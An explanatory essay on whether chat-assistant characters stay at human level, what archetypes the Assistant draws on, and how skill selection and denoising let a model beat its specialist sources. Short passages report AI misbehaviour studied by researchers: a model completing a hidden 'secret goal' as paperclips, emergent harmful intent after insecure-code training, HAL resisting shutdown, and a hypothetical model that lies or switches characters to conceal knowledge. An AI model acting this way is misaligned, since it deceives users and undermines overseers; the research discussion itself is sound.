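# Chat assistant personas as characters with no human counterpart

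## What does it mean to say that a simulated character stays at human level?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers train the network on a vast body of text, mostly written by people, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A network with only this training is called a *base model*.

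That procedure doesn't give a base model a voice of its own. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with two versions of a short story, both completed by a variant of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had some extra training in following instructions. In both, Pat watches a demonstration in which a bowling ball and a leaf are dropped at the same moment inside a vacuum chamber. When the story introduces Pat as a physicist, Pat predicts that the two will fall at the same rate. When it introduces Pat as someone who has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the narration then corrects Pat, since a vacuum has no air resistance. So the network could produce the correct physics in both cases, and it presumably gave the untutored Pat a wrong answer because such a person would tend to give that answer.

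A language model produces the words of a *character*, or persona, which is distinct from the model itself. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author and its personas to the people in the author's stories. In a chat system, the character who answers the user is *the Assistant*. Developers can get a crude Assistant from a base model by giving it a script with a few lines describing a helpful AI, some sample exchanges, and then the user's question. They then adjust the network on dialogues of this kind, in a stage called *post-training*, to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines a character that the base model could already play.

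The distinction between the network and the character it simulates matters when measuring ability. In an experiment that Andreas reviews, Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 percent of the answers were truthful after a neutral prompt, 58 percent when the prompt credited them to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, and under 20 percent when it opened with conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave hints about the questions. The network was the same each time, so these percentages describe the characters it simulated.

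Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use "simulator" for the model together with the loop that draws tokens from it. They point out that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. The claim worth examining is therefore that a character stays at human level. The same claim about the model is easily refuted, since one network can write a physicist, a novelist and a tax adviser.

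A "character" here is less fixed than a part in a play. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chat assistant, gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply. Shanahan and colleagues observe that the assistant will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers just as well. Several objects were still possible, and the assistant had never settled on one. The researchers think of the character in the same way, as a range of possible speakers that narrows as the conversation goes on.

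### The human-level premise

The reasoning behind the claim that characters stay at human level goes like this:

1. People wrote the text on which the model trained.
2. The model learns to continue a text as its author would have continued it.
3. So each character that the model plays is about as able as some author.

We can call this the *human-level premise*. Step 1 is close enough to true because people wrote most of the training text. Andreas acknowledges that automated processes produced some of it, and Marks and colleagues add that the training data now includes information about earlier chatbots.

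There is decent evidence for step 2, some of it from a small experiment by Andreas, who trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some authors believe every statement in a set A, some believe every statement in a different set B, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, and no article is labeled with its author's kind. Although the training articles contradicted one another, the network wrote each new article as one kind of author would. Of the new articles, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and the remaining 36 percent fitted only an author who believes both sets. A simple linear classifier could identify the author's kind from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy.

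The training data already included authors who believe both sets, which matters for everything below. Andreas did not try the harder case, where the training data comes only from A authors and B authors and someone then asks the model for an article that draws on both.

Step 3 comes from a different line of work, on whether imitating people might be a safe way to build powerful AI. Neither Andreas nor Shanahan and colleagues take this step. Andreas asks whether a model can represent an author's beliefs and goals at all, stresses that the models of 2022 did so inconsistently, and proposes no limit on ability. Shanahan and colleagues speak of an infinity of possible characters.

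### Who has relied on it

An early example is the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). It proposed putting a household of people at a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, and training a predictor on the record. The poster hoped that enough of the resulting imitations could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, because they could think much faster than a person and there could be very many of them. In the comments, the poster was confident that seven billion would be enough, since one imitation could monitor each living person, and thought it plausible that a thousand might be enough.

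The poster argued that somebody in a position of power over even seven billion fast-running agents could keep them in check, much as people have long maintained power structures over large populations. This argument depends on the agents having only human-level intelligence, and the design included a way to enforce that limit. Each household would get a number, and an operator who wanted household 2 would put a 2 in front of the input. The predictor could then learn from everybody's data and still respond as the members of that one household would.

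One commenter doubted that a simulated character would stay at human level. They argued that planning without human limitations is presumably simpler to describe than planning with all of them, so a learner might learn the superhuman version. The poster replied that nobody in the data behaves like a superhuman planner, so the data would rule that hypothesis out. The commenter thought this was a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was, because a neural network might learn planning in general first and human limitations only later, with a dangerous period in between.

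In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. In response to the worry about superhuman planning, they argue that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from the behaviour of something that takes over the world just to be sure of reaching its goal, and that a predictor good enough to be dangerous would be good enough to tell them apart.

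Cohen and Hutter extend the premise to fiction. They think a model given the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI could not continue it with a character who really is superintelligent, because the human author it imitates does not know how to take over the world. That author can at best describe the broad strategy of a character who does so in the story. The character's abilities are therefore limited to what the author could write, however clever the author says the character is.

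*Against mimicry*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI safety, lists the human-level ceiling as a drawback because the person whom the AI imitates may not be very good at the task. Robot control systems already do things that a human operator could hardly do by hand. The page suggests having the AI imitate a person who has another AI to help, which raises the ceiling by giving the AI something more able to copy.

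### Authors have specialities and the Assistant does not

The problem with step 3 is that the Assistant is not "about as able as" any single author. Every author knows a few fields well and most fields badly or not at all, but the Assistant can competently answer a question about tax law, then one about solvents, then one about Finnish grammar. Even if a specialist could have given each of these answers, no single author could have given them all.

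An *ability profile*, a list of how well someone does in each field, is more useful here than an overall level. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

| | Tax law | Organic chemistry | Finnish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lawyer | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chemist | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Translator | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Assistant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In each column, at least one person scores higher than the Assistant. But the Assistant's average is double anyone else's, and none of the rows above resembles its row.

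The slip in step 3 is a familiar one in logic. Write c(f) for the character's ability in field f, and a(i, f) for the ability of author i in that field. Training on human text might support this claim:

- For every field f there is some author i with c(f) ≤ a(i, f).

The premise as it stands needs a stronger one:

- There is some author i such that, for every field f, c(f) ≤ a(i, f).

The table is consistent with the weaker claim but not the stronger one. To infer the stronger claim from the weaker, we would need a reason to think that a character always has a single author's profile. The household numbers in *Just Imitate Humans?* would provide one, but chat assistants have nothing like them. Developers post-train for a character who is helpful and accurate on any subject, and no household in the record fits that description.

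A defender of the premise could reply that each conversation is like one article in Andreas's encyclopedia. A conversation about tax reads as though a tax lawyer wrote it, and a separate one about solvents reads as though a chemist did, so neither text requires an impossible author. This reply holds when each conversation stays on one subject, but a user can ask about both in the same conversation, and an Assistant that answered the tax question well does not usually become ignorant of chemistry. That text fits only an author who knows both fields, like the encyclopedia authors who believed both sets of statements. Such authors wrote a third of the articles in the toy world, but in the real world only a few people know two distant fields well, and nobody knows every field well.

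The other obvious fix is to let the "author" be a group. *Just Imitate Humans?* already copied households, and Arbital suggested a person plus a machine. But being about as able as some group of people is hardly a limit, because the group could be everyone who ever wrote anything down.

### Three things that "human level" could mean

Much of the disagreement goes away once "human level" has a definite meaning. It could mean that the character never does better in any field than the best people in that field. The objection from breadth does not apply to this meaning. The argument about fictional superintelligences depends on this meaning, because that argument is about whether any human could write the plan.

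Post-training could undermine this sense. The premise concerns what a character gets from human text, but reinforcement learning can in principle add abilities that were never in the text. Marks and colleagues mention the networks that learned superhuman chess and Go with no human games to copy. It is unsettled how far anything similar happens when developers post-train a language model. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in the training data, and another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to base models for a related reason. They write that the line between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning.

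A character can also fall short of every author. Marks and colleagues list errors such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". They attribute these to limits in the model, much as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a scientist who is wrong about it too. So a real Assistant's abilities are less even than the row of eights in the table, and it fails at some tasks that any educated adult can do.

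"Human level" could instead mean human level *over all fields together*, so that some person has, or could have, the character's whole profile of abilities. This is the literal reading of step 3, and the Assistant is a counterexample. The Assistant also poses some difficulty for Cohen and Hutter, whose standard for a good imitator is that nobody can tell it from a human, because a few questions from unrelated fields would distinguish it from any human alive. They could fairly respond that their paper is about systems trained purely to imitate people, and that competence in many fields falls far short of control over humanity. Still, the safety they describe has to rest on the limit in each field, plus some reason to think that combining the fields adds nothing dangerous, since it can't rest on the whole profile being human.

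Last, it could mean human level *per hour of work*. Nobody who relied on the premise seems to have believed this. *Just Imitate Humans?* presented speed and numbers as the whole attraction of the imitations, but still called them human-level because each decision would be one a person might have made.

Even there, speed made the imitation less faithful. A commenter noticed that a fast imitation would soon have taken in more than the people supplying the data could ever read, so the data would contain no example of how a person who remembers all that behaves. The poster agreed that, under the scheme as described, a perfect imitation of someone writing a program would act like a programmer who has amnesia between steps and works from notes. The poster thought the imitations could still do most tasks competently, but no longer claimed that they could learn new skills from a textbook.

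## Who or what is the assistant modelled on?

If no author has the Assistant's combination of abilities, whose text is the network continuing when it writes the Assistant's lines? The obvious candidates are helpful professionals, computers in science fiction, earlier chatbots, and reference books written by many people, but each explains only part of the Assistant.

### Fourteen sample conversations

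The Assistant began as a short script. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that now makes Claude, wanted a general-purpose text assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. They tried simple methods first, including a prompt for a base model. As Marks and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained a short introduction, which presented the speaker as a polite and knowledgeable AI happy to help with almost anything, and fourteen conversations in which the Assistant behaves helpfully. The user's question opened a fifteenth conversation, and a good continuation was whatever the speaker in the first fourteen would say next.

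"Almost anything" is an unusually broad scope for a job description. A tax lawyer, for example, doesn't offer help with Finnish. The script therefore required breadth from the start, but it didn't describe what kind of being would have it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that this character was badly underspecified. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, illustrates the point with an actor who is cast in mid-2022 as a "helpful, honest, harmless AI assistant". The actor can't tell from that description whether to sound robotic, sarcastic, or like HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. ChatGPT's first standing instructions would have been little more help, since they began by saying that Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI.

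In the discussion under the essay, nostalgebraist suggested that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants, and perhaps all of them, are either choices people made early on, perhaps without much thought, or unspecified details that the models filled in. On this view, telling the character that it is a language model doesn't help much, because the description is circular. To predict what a language model would say, the network needs examples of what language models say, and in 2021 there were few conversations with a capable one to learn from.

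One reader objected that Claude starts from a much fuller description. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model checks candidate replies against a written account of how the character should behave. nostalgebraist agreed that this was the right basic approach and wanted it to replace the separate training for helpfulness and harmlessness. But a long account of someone's values can omit how much chemistry they know, so the objection does little to settle where the Assistant's range comes from.

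The same reader proposed an experiment in which the assistant is modelled on a real person. A developer could choose Abraham Lincoln, for example, and favour replies that are consistent with everything he wrote and, to a much lesser extent, with what others wrote about him. If some oddity of chat assistants disappeared in the Lincoln version, that would suggest that the usual character is not coherent enough. A Lincoln assistant would have a human counterpart, and the human-level premise would fit it well. It should also know nothing about Python, provided the developer could keep modern knowledge out of its answers, which is a problem in itself.

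### The helpful professional

Marks and colleagues' *persona selection model* is an account of what the Assistant is modelled on. During pretraining, a network learns many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about which of them the Assistant resembles. A patient, accurate reply makes characters who would reply that way more likely and others less likely.

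In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence about which characters those are. They took three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and listed 275 roles, including a lawyer, a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. One of the questions was how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work.

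While a model wrote its answers, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that were in character to get a vector, a long list of numbers. They got a vector for the default Assistant by asking the same questions without assigning a role.

A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most. In all three models, this direction ran from bohemians, bards and other colourful characters at one end to analysts, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay at the consultants' end, about 0.03 from the edge if the full spread of the roles counts as 1. On the other leading directions it lay much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* directly:

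- Assistant Axis = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations, or subtracting one, while it writes. Adding pushes the character towards the Assistant and subtracting pushes it away.

This may be circular, because a model told to be a lawyer will often answer as an AI that can give legal advice, so the lawyer's vector may partly be the Assistant's own. Lu and colleagues partly address this by also steering two base models, which had no post-trained Assistant. When these models finished sentences such as "My job is to" with the axis added, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and the like, and less often people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already had, and that the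 association with being an AI came later.

So the Assistant's manners come from the professional it is modelled on. This probably also explains why Claude writes about "our ancestors" when asked why people crave sugar, and why a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such slips to the human characters the Assistant draws on.

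The Assistant can still be distinguished from a human professional. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it usually gave its own name and its maker's. When researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. An economist produced the same way came from São Paulo. A human professional has a birthplace and a career, and knows one field well and most others badly because of that career.

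*Generalist* was among the roles closest to the Assistant in all three models, and *interpreter* and *synthesizer* were among the closest in two. But a human generalist isn't a full counterpart to the Assistant, because a human gives up depth to get breadth. On the ten-point scale of the invented ability profiles, a good generalist might score four in each of tax law, chemistry and Finnish, while the Assistant scores eight in all three.

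It would be a mistake to rely on the label anyway, since Gemma's list of closest roles also includes *specialist*. Lu and colleagues chose their questions to bring out differences in personality, so two characters that are close on this map have a similar outlook and manner, but their closeness is very weak evidence of whether they know the same things.

### The computer in the story

Characters who know every subject and answer at once are familiar from fiction. The ship's computer in a space adventure, for example, can give the boiling point of a solvent and then translate a distress call. This kind of character fits the Assistant's range and speed better than any human archetype does.

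There is good evidence that fiction influences the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about an AI that takes over the world, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a model's early training text and got a worse-behaved assistant. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than the paperclips because Tice and colleagues changed the text and observed the result.

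Fiction can't supply the answers, though, because the ship's computer, like Cohen and Hutter's fictional superintelligences, can't know more chemistry than the novelist did. The chemistry has to come from text that chemists wrote. If the fictional computer contributes to the Assistant's range, it presumably does so by making a correct answer the expected next line, whatever the subject.

### The chatbots that came before

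Real machines had also talked to people before 2021. Researchers can identify *features* in a network, which are patterns of activation associated with a recognisable topic or trait. Marks and colleagues report that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, are commonly active when a model is writing the Assistant's side of a conversation. They take this to mean that the model's stock of characters includes nonhuman ones, so the Assistant's resemblance to consultants can only be part of the explanation.

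Alexa would explain some of the assistant's politeness and readiness to take any request, but it is a poor source for the assistant's answers. Alexa could set a timer or read out the weather, and a model that imitated it faithfully would be far less able than the average author in the training text.

Later models have better predecessors to copy, such as ChatGPT. Marks and colleagues say that text about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants play. They suggest that the concept of an AI assistant may be building up from one generation to the next. One reader of *the void* similarly said that developers left a gap in the original script, and that what people say about language models has since partly filled it. A newly trained Assistant might therefore have a close counterpart in last year's Assistant. But at least one assistant in the series must have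 got its range from another source, and this doesn't explain what that source was.

### Books that no one person wrote

The human-level premise assumes that a text has a single human author. Much reference text doesn't fit this assumption. A Wikipedia article can have hundreds of editors, who correct each other and remove each other's stylistic habits until the article has a consistent voice that isn't any one editor's. Large textbooks also go through editors, reviewers and successive editions. Andreas's toy encyclopedia simplified this by having one author for each article.

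This matters because the network is trained only on the text. The articles on solvents and Finnish cases have the same even tone, so neither a reader nor a network can tell from the tone that the author is ignorant of anything. The natural guess is that the author knows all of it. Collective authorship thus gives the training text something close to an author who knows what both the A authors and the B authors know. Andreas's experiment included such an author, though they are mostly missing from real life.

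Some of the post-training material also has many authors. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the model it later developed into ChatGPT, on chat sessions that people had written, and then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies. The resulting character's manner comes from what a group of people liked, and it needn't match the manner of any one of them.

Of the four candidates, the collective reference work is the only one with both the range and the answers, but it lacks nearly everything else. An encyclopedia can't correct a mistaken assumption in a reader's question or help with a problem that no editor thought of. It isn't written in the first person. And although the whole work covers every field, each article covers only one, so the text offers few examples of an author applying knowledge of both solvents and Finnish grammar to the same problem.

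The Assistant is not a copy of any one of these candidates. Lu and colleagues describe it as an amalgamation of many archetypes. Roughly, its manner comes from professionals, the idea of a machine that one can ask anything comes from fiction and earlier chatbots, and its answers come from everything people have written about each subject. Skill selection, the way a model draws on the right writers for each question, needs a separate explanation.

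### Writing a new archetype on purpose

Some traits that developers want are rare in every source. Marks and colleagues list a few: uncertainty about one's own nature, comfort with being switched off or modified, the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and comfort with having no lasting memory. Few people need any of these, and fictional AIs are often bad models for them. HAL, for example, resists being switched off. The researchers think developers who want the Assistant to have these traits should probably write the missing archetype themselves and add it to the training text.

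They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to do this. Willison (2026) recounts on his weblog how it came to light. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic published the new constitution soon afterwards.

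The constitution suggests that Claude start by asking what a conscientious and effective human professional would do in its position, and then adjust for the differences. Claude often can't check whom it is talking to or stop to consult a colleague. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The constitution also describes Claude as having a mix of abilities that no professional has, already superhuman in some respects and well below professional standard in others.

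A document like this can change the result of the later search for a counterpart. If it works as Marks and colleagues hope, the best match for Claude in the training text will be a description of Claude.

### One character or many voices?

The Assistant might be several characters that share a name, rather than the single character modelled on a mix of sources described so far.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make the broadest case for thinking of the Assistant in collective terms. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use and reorganise what other people know. On this view, it is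 also a mistake to look for the Assistant's human counterpart, because its answers come from the accumulated writing of a great many people.

This view is about models, though, and is compatible with a model producing a definite character. A bureaucracy is also a social technology, and its letters can all sound as if one official wrote them. Whether the Assistant is a unified character depends on how it behaves.

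Some of the assistant's behaviour is not very unified. nostalgebraist (2026), in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, thinks the characters are getting less coherent as the models get more capable. Older assistants read like someone conversing by rote, with the same templates every time, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 vary more and will abandon an approach halfway through. These are subjective impressions. It is also unclear whether they are evidence against the assistant being a single speaker, since people who think aloud change direction all the time and the old uniformity may have come from a lack of detail in the characters.

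Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations and measured where each reply fell on the Assistant Axis. The character stayed near its default when users asked for help with coding or writing, but it drifted far from it in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or whether AIs are conscious. The content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell. The character's position one turn earlier mattered much less. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

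Marks and colleagues pose a harder problem in a thought experiment about a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies and the user never notices the switch. A network could do the same with expertise, playing a lawyer for a tax question and a chemist for a question about solvents, while presenting both as the Assistant.

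The main evidence against such a patchwork is that changing one part of the character tends to change the rest. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code in response to simple requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This broad change did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. After training on old-fashioned bird names, an assistant answered as if it were the nineteenth century and said the United States had 38 states. These results make more sense if each training example is evidence about one person than if the programmer, the moralist and the historian are separate speakers who share a name.

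The character's preferences can affect what the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues started a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, then had the model finish the message with the result. In one example, where heads meant the task it likes, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the message, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds.

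All of this is evidence that the Assistant has a unified temperament and values, but a group can have those too. *The Economist* prints most of its articles without a byline and in a single house style, so a reader could easily imagine its author as one dry, confident, well-travelled person. The reader could then predict the tone and politics of next week's issue rather well, but would be wrong to think that one person had learned everything in the magazine. The persona experiments leave open whether the Assistant's knowledge belongs to one character in any stronger sense than the magazine's knowledge belongs to this imagined author. The most reasonable reading is that the Assistant is one slightly unsteady character with knowledge that only a group of people has ever had.

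How the Assistant compares with people depends heavily on the counterpart chosen. If the lawyer, the chemist and the translator from the invented table shared an office, and a receptionist sent each question to the right one, the office would score nine in every field. The Assistant is far above any one person in the table but below this office, so anyone who calls it superhuman, or denies that it is, has to say which comparison they mean.

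The table leaves out the work that specialists in a real institution must do to share what they know. If a client wants to know whether Finnish law taxes a particular solvent as a fuel, the specialists in chemistry, tax law and Finnish have to explain their parts of the problem to each other before anyone can answer. The Assistant has all three kinds of knowledge available in the same conversation, though it could still fail to combine them.

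## How can a model trained on specialists outdo every one of them?

An office that sends each question to the right specialist beats the Assistant in the invented table, and the Assistant beats any one specialist in the office. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates comparisons like these into four senses of "superhuman". He imagines a test with numerical answers. Write t for the true answer to a question, m for the machine's answer, hᵢ for the answer of person i out of n people, and E[…] for the average over all questions. The size of an error is its squared distance from the truth. In slightly simplified notation, the machine is superhuman in the

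- *weak* sense if its error is no larger than the average of the people's errors: E[(t − m)²] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E[(t − hᵢ)²]
- *medium* sense if its error is no larger than the error of the people's average answer: E[(t − m)²] ≤ E[(t − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²]
- *strong* sense if its error is no larger than that of the person who does best on the whole test: E[(t − m)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(t − hᵢ)²]
- *super-strong* sense if its error is no larger than we would get by picking the best person afresh for each question: E[(t − m)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (t − hᵢ)²]

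The first two differ because errors can cancel. Suppose a jar holds 100 beans, and two people guess 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Their average guess is 105, which has a squared error of 25. Cunningham calls this *noise*. If people's answers scatter around the truth, a model that consistently gives the average answer does better than the average person.

The weak and medium senses don't bear much on the human-level premise, though, because under that premise a character is about as able as *some* author, who could be the best one. The strong sense is the best-single-person standard, where we choose one person for the whole test. The super-strong sense is the best-person-per-question standard, where we can choose a different person for each question. Their formulas differ only in the order of "min" and "E". Step 3 of the argument for the premise doesn't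 account for the difference between these two standards.

Cunningham thinks a model that only imitates people can easily be superhuman in the first three senses, but that the fourth requires something more, such as combining facts that no one person has.

### A lawyer and a cryptographer

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot that can discuss both cryptography and international law with a group of people in which a cryptographer and a lawyer each take the questions in their own field. A model can end up behaving like this group even though nobody directs each question to the right expert.

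Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that the lawyer and the cryptographer each answer correctly 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's. On a test with as many questions about law as about cryptography, each of them averages 60 percent. But people mostly write about what they know, so suppose also that the lawyer wrote 80 percent of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 80 percent of the text about cryptography. If a model reproduces this mixture, giving each answer as often as it occurs in the text, then its accuracy on law is

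- 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 72% + 6% = 78%

and the same sum gives 78 percent for cryptography.

| | Law | Cryptography | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cryptographer | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Model, specialists write 80% of their field's text | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Model, specialists write 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model, specialists write 20% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| The right specialist every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

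With an 80 percent share, the model does better overall than either person, although it is worse than the lawyer at law and the cryptographer at cryptography. It has no knowledge beyond what they had between them, but it does better overall because they never wrote down most of the bad answers they would have given.

If a specialist's share is s, the model's accuracy is 30% + 60% × s. When s is one half, the model is no more accurate than either person, and below that it is less accurate than both.

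Cunningham calls this mechanism *specialization*. A language model will answer a question about water like a hydrologist and one about insects like an entomologist, because those are the people who usually write the answers. He expects the same of a model trained to find tumours on scans labelled by several radiologists, one of whom works with children and another with animals. But he conjectures that if everyone wrote about everything, the model would learn an average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person knew best.

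### The condition on who writes what

Abreu and colleagues use the name *skill selection* for the same idea and work out when it succeeds. In their terminology, an expert is anybody who supplies training text, however little they know. A network that learns this text perfectly ends up with a mixture of the experts:

- f̄(y | x) = Σᵢ g(i | x) · fᵢ(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i would continue it with the answer y, and g(i | x) is the probability that expert i is writing. For a question about law, g is 0.8 for the lawyer and 0.2 for the cryptographer.

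Because x includes everything in the prompt, it can contain clues about the writer. If a document opens in a way that only the cryptographer would write, g for the cryptographer is close to 1, and the model should then answer questions about law as badly as the cryptographer does. The network that Andreas trained on his toy encyclopedia did something similar. So the model mixes its sources only when the text leaves it unclear who the author is, as a bare question does.

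*Transcendence* is the term that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, introduced for a model that beats all its sources. If R is the average score on a test, the definition is

- R(model) > maxᵢ R(expert i)

which is the best-single-person standard again, with scores in place of errors and a strict inequality.

Theorem 2.1 in Abreu and colleagues gives a condition for transcendence with two experts. Let r₁ and r₂ be their expected scores on a question, and let g₁ and g₂ be their shares of the text about it, which add up to 1. The model's expected score on that question is g₁r₁ + g₂r₂. If it beats both experts over the whole test, then

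- it beats expert 1, so E[g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ − r₁] = E[g₂(r₂ − r₁)] > 0
- it beats expert 2, so E[g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ − r₂] = E[g₁(r₁ − r₂)] > 0

and adding the two lines gives

- E[(r₁ − r₂)(g₁ − g₂)] > 0

In words, the expert who is better at a question must also tend to write more about it. With the lawyer as expert 1, a question about law gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and a question about cryptography gives (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36, so the average is 0.36. That equals the sum of the model's margins over the lawyer and the cryptographer, which are 18 points each. When each specialist writes half of the text in both fields, g₁ − g₂ is always zero, and so is the average.

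The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer is right 90 percent of the time in both fields, the cryptographer is right 30 percent of the time in both, and the lawyer writes 80 percent of everything. The average is again 0.36 and the model still scores 78 percent, but the lawyer now scores 90, so the model beats the cryptographer by 48 points and loses to the lawyer by 12. The theorem only requires the two margins to have a positive sum, so it can't rule out cases where one person is better at everything.

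### Five thousand small specialities

It would be hard to check any of this on real text, because nobody has a list of what each author knows. Abreu and colleagues therefore took a network of facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and had an OpenAI model replace the names with fictional ones, so that no language model could have learned the answers beforehand. The resulting network had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by about 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss.

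An algorithm then grouped related facts into 5,000 clusters, which served as fields of expertise. Each simulated specialist knew 1 percent or 10 percent of all the facts, depending on the run, and was more accurate in some clusters than in others. When a specialist didn't know a fact, they believed a false version that replaced the right entity with another of the same type.

The specialists wrote paragraphs about the entities. When the entity had a fact attached to it, the specialist included that fact with probability

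- α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the specialist's accuracy in that cluster and α is a number that the researchers varied between 0.8 and 1. At α = 1, specialists never write about a cluster they know nothing about. At α = 0.8, they include a fifth of the facts from such clusters, all of them wrong. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a million of these paragraphs and had it complete every fact in the world.

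With enough specialists, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when each specialist knew only 1 percent of the facts. Accuracy rose with α, so it helped when specialists kept to their own subjects. The theory of skill selection predicts both results.

Selection may not explain all of the accuracy, though. Suppose for simplicity that each specialist knows a cluster either perfectly or not at all. At 1 percent coverage and α = 0.8, for every specialist who writes a fact correctly there are 99 who don't know it, about 20 of whom write a false version. A model that merely reproduced this mixture would be right less than 5 percent of the time. To do well, it would have to pick the most common answer, and the false versions would have to differ from each other. Abreu and colleagues present the experiment as a model of nonexperts who share misconceptions, but in the procedure they describe,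 each specialist seems to get their own false versions. So some of the accuracy probably comes from errors cancelling out.

### When errors cancel

Abreu and colleagues call that second mechanism *skill denoising*. It depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how closely a program follows the model's probabilities when it draws the next token. At temperature 1, it follows them exactly. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the most probable token even more probable. Near zero, the program almost always picks that token.

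Suppose the model assigns a 78 percent probability to the right answer on a question about law and 22 percent to a single wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.5 it gives the right answer 93 percent of the time, and at 0.25 more than 99 percent. If every question about law is like this, the model is better at law than the lawyer at these temperatures. Low temperature also works when each specialist writes half the text, because the right answer still has 60 percent of the probability and so remains the most likely.

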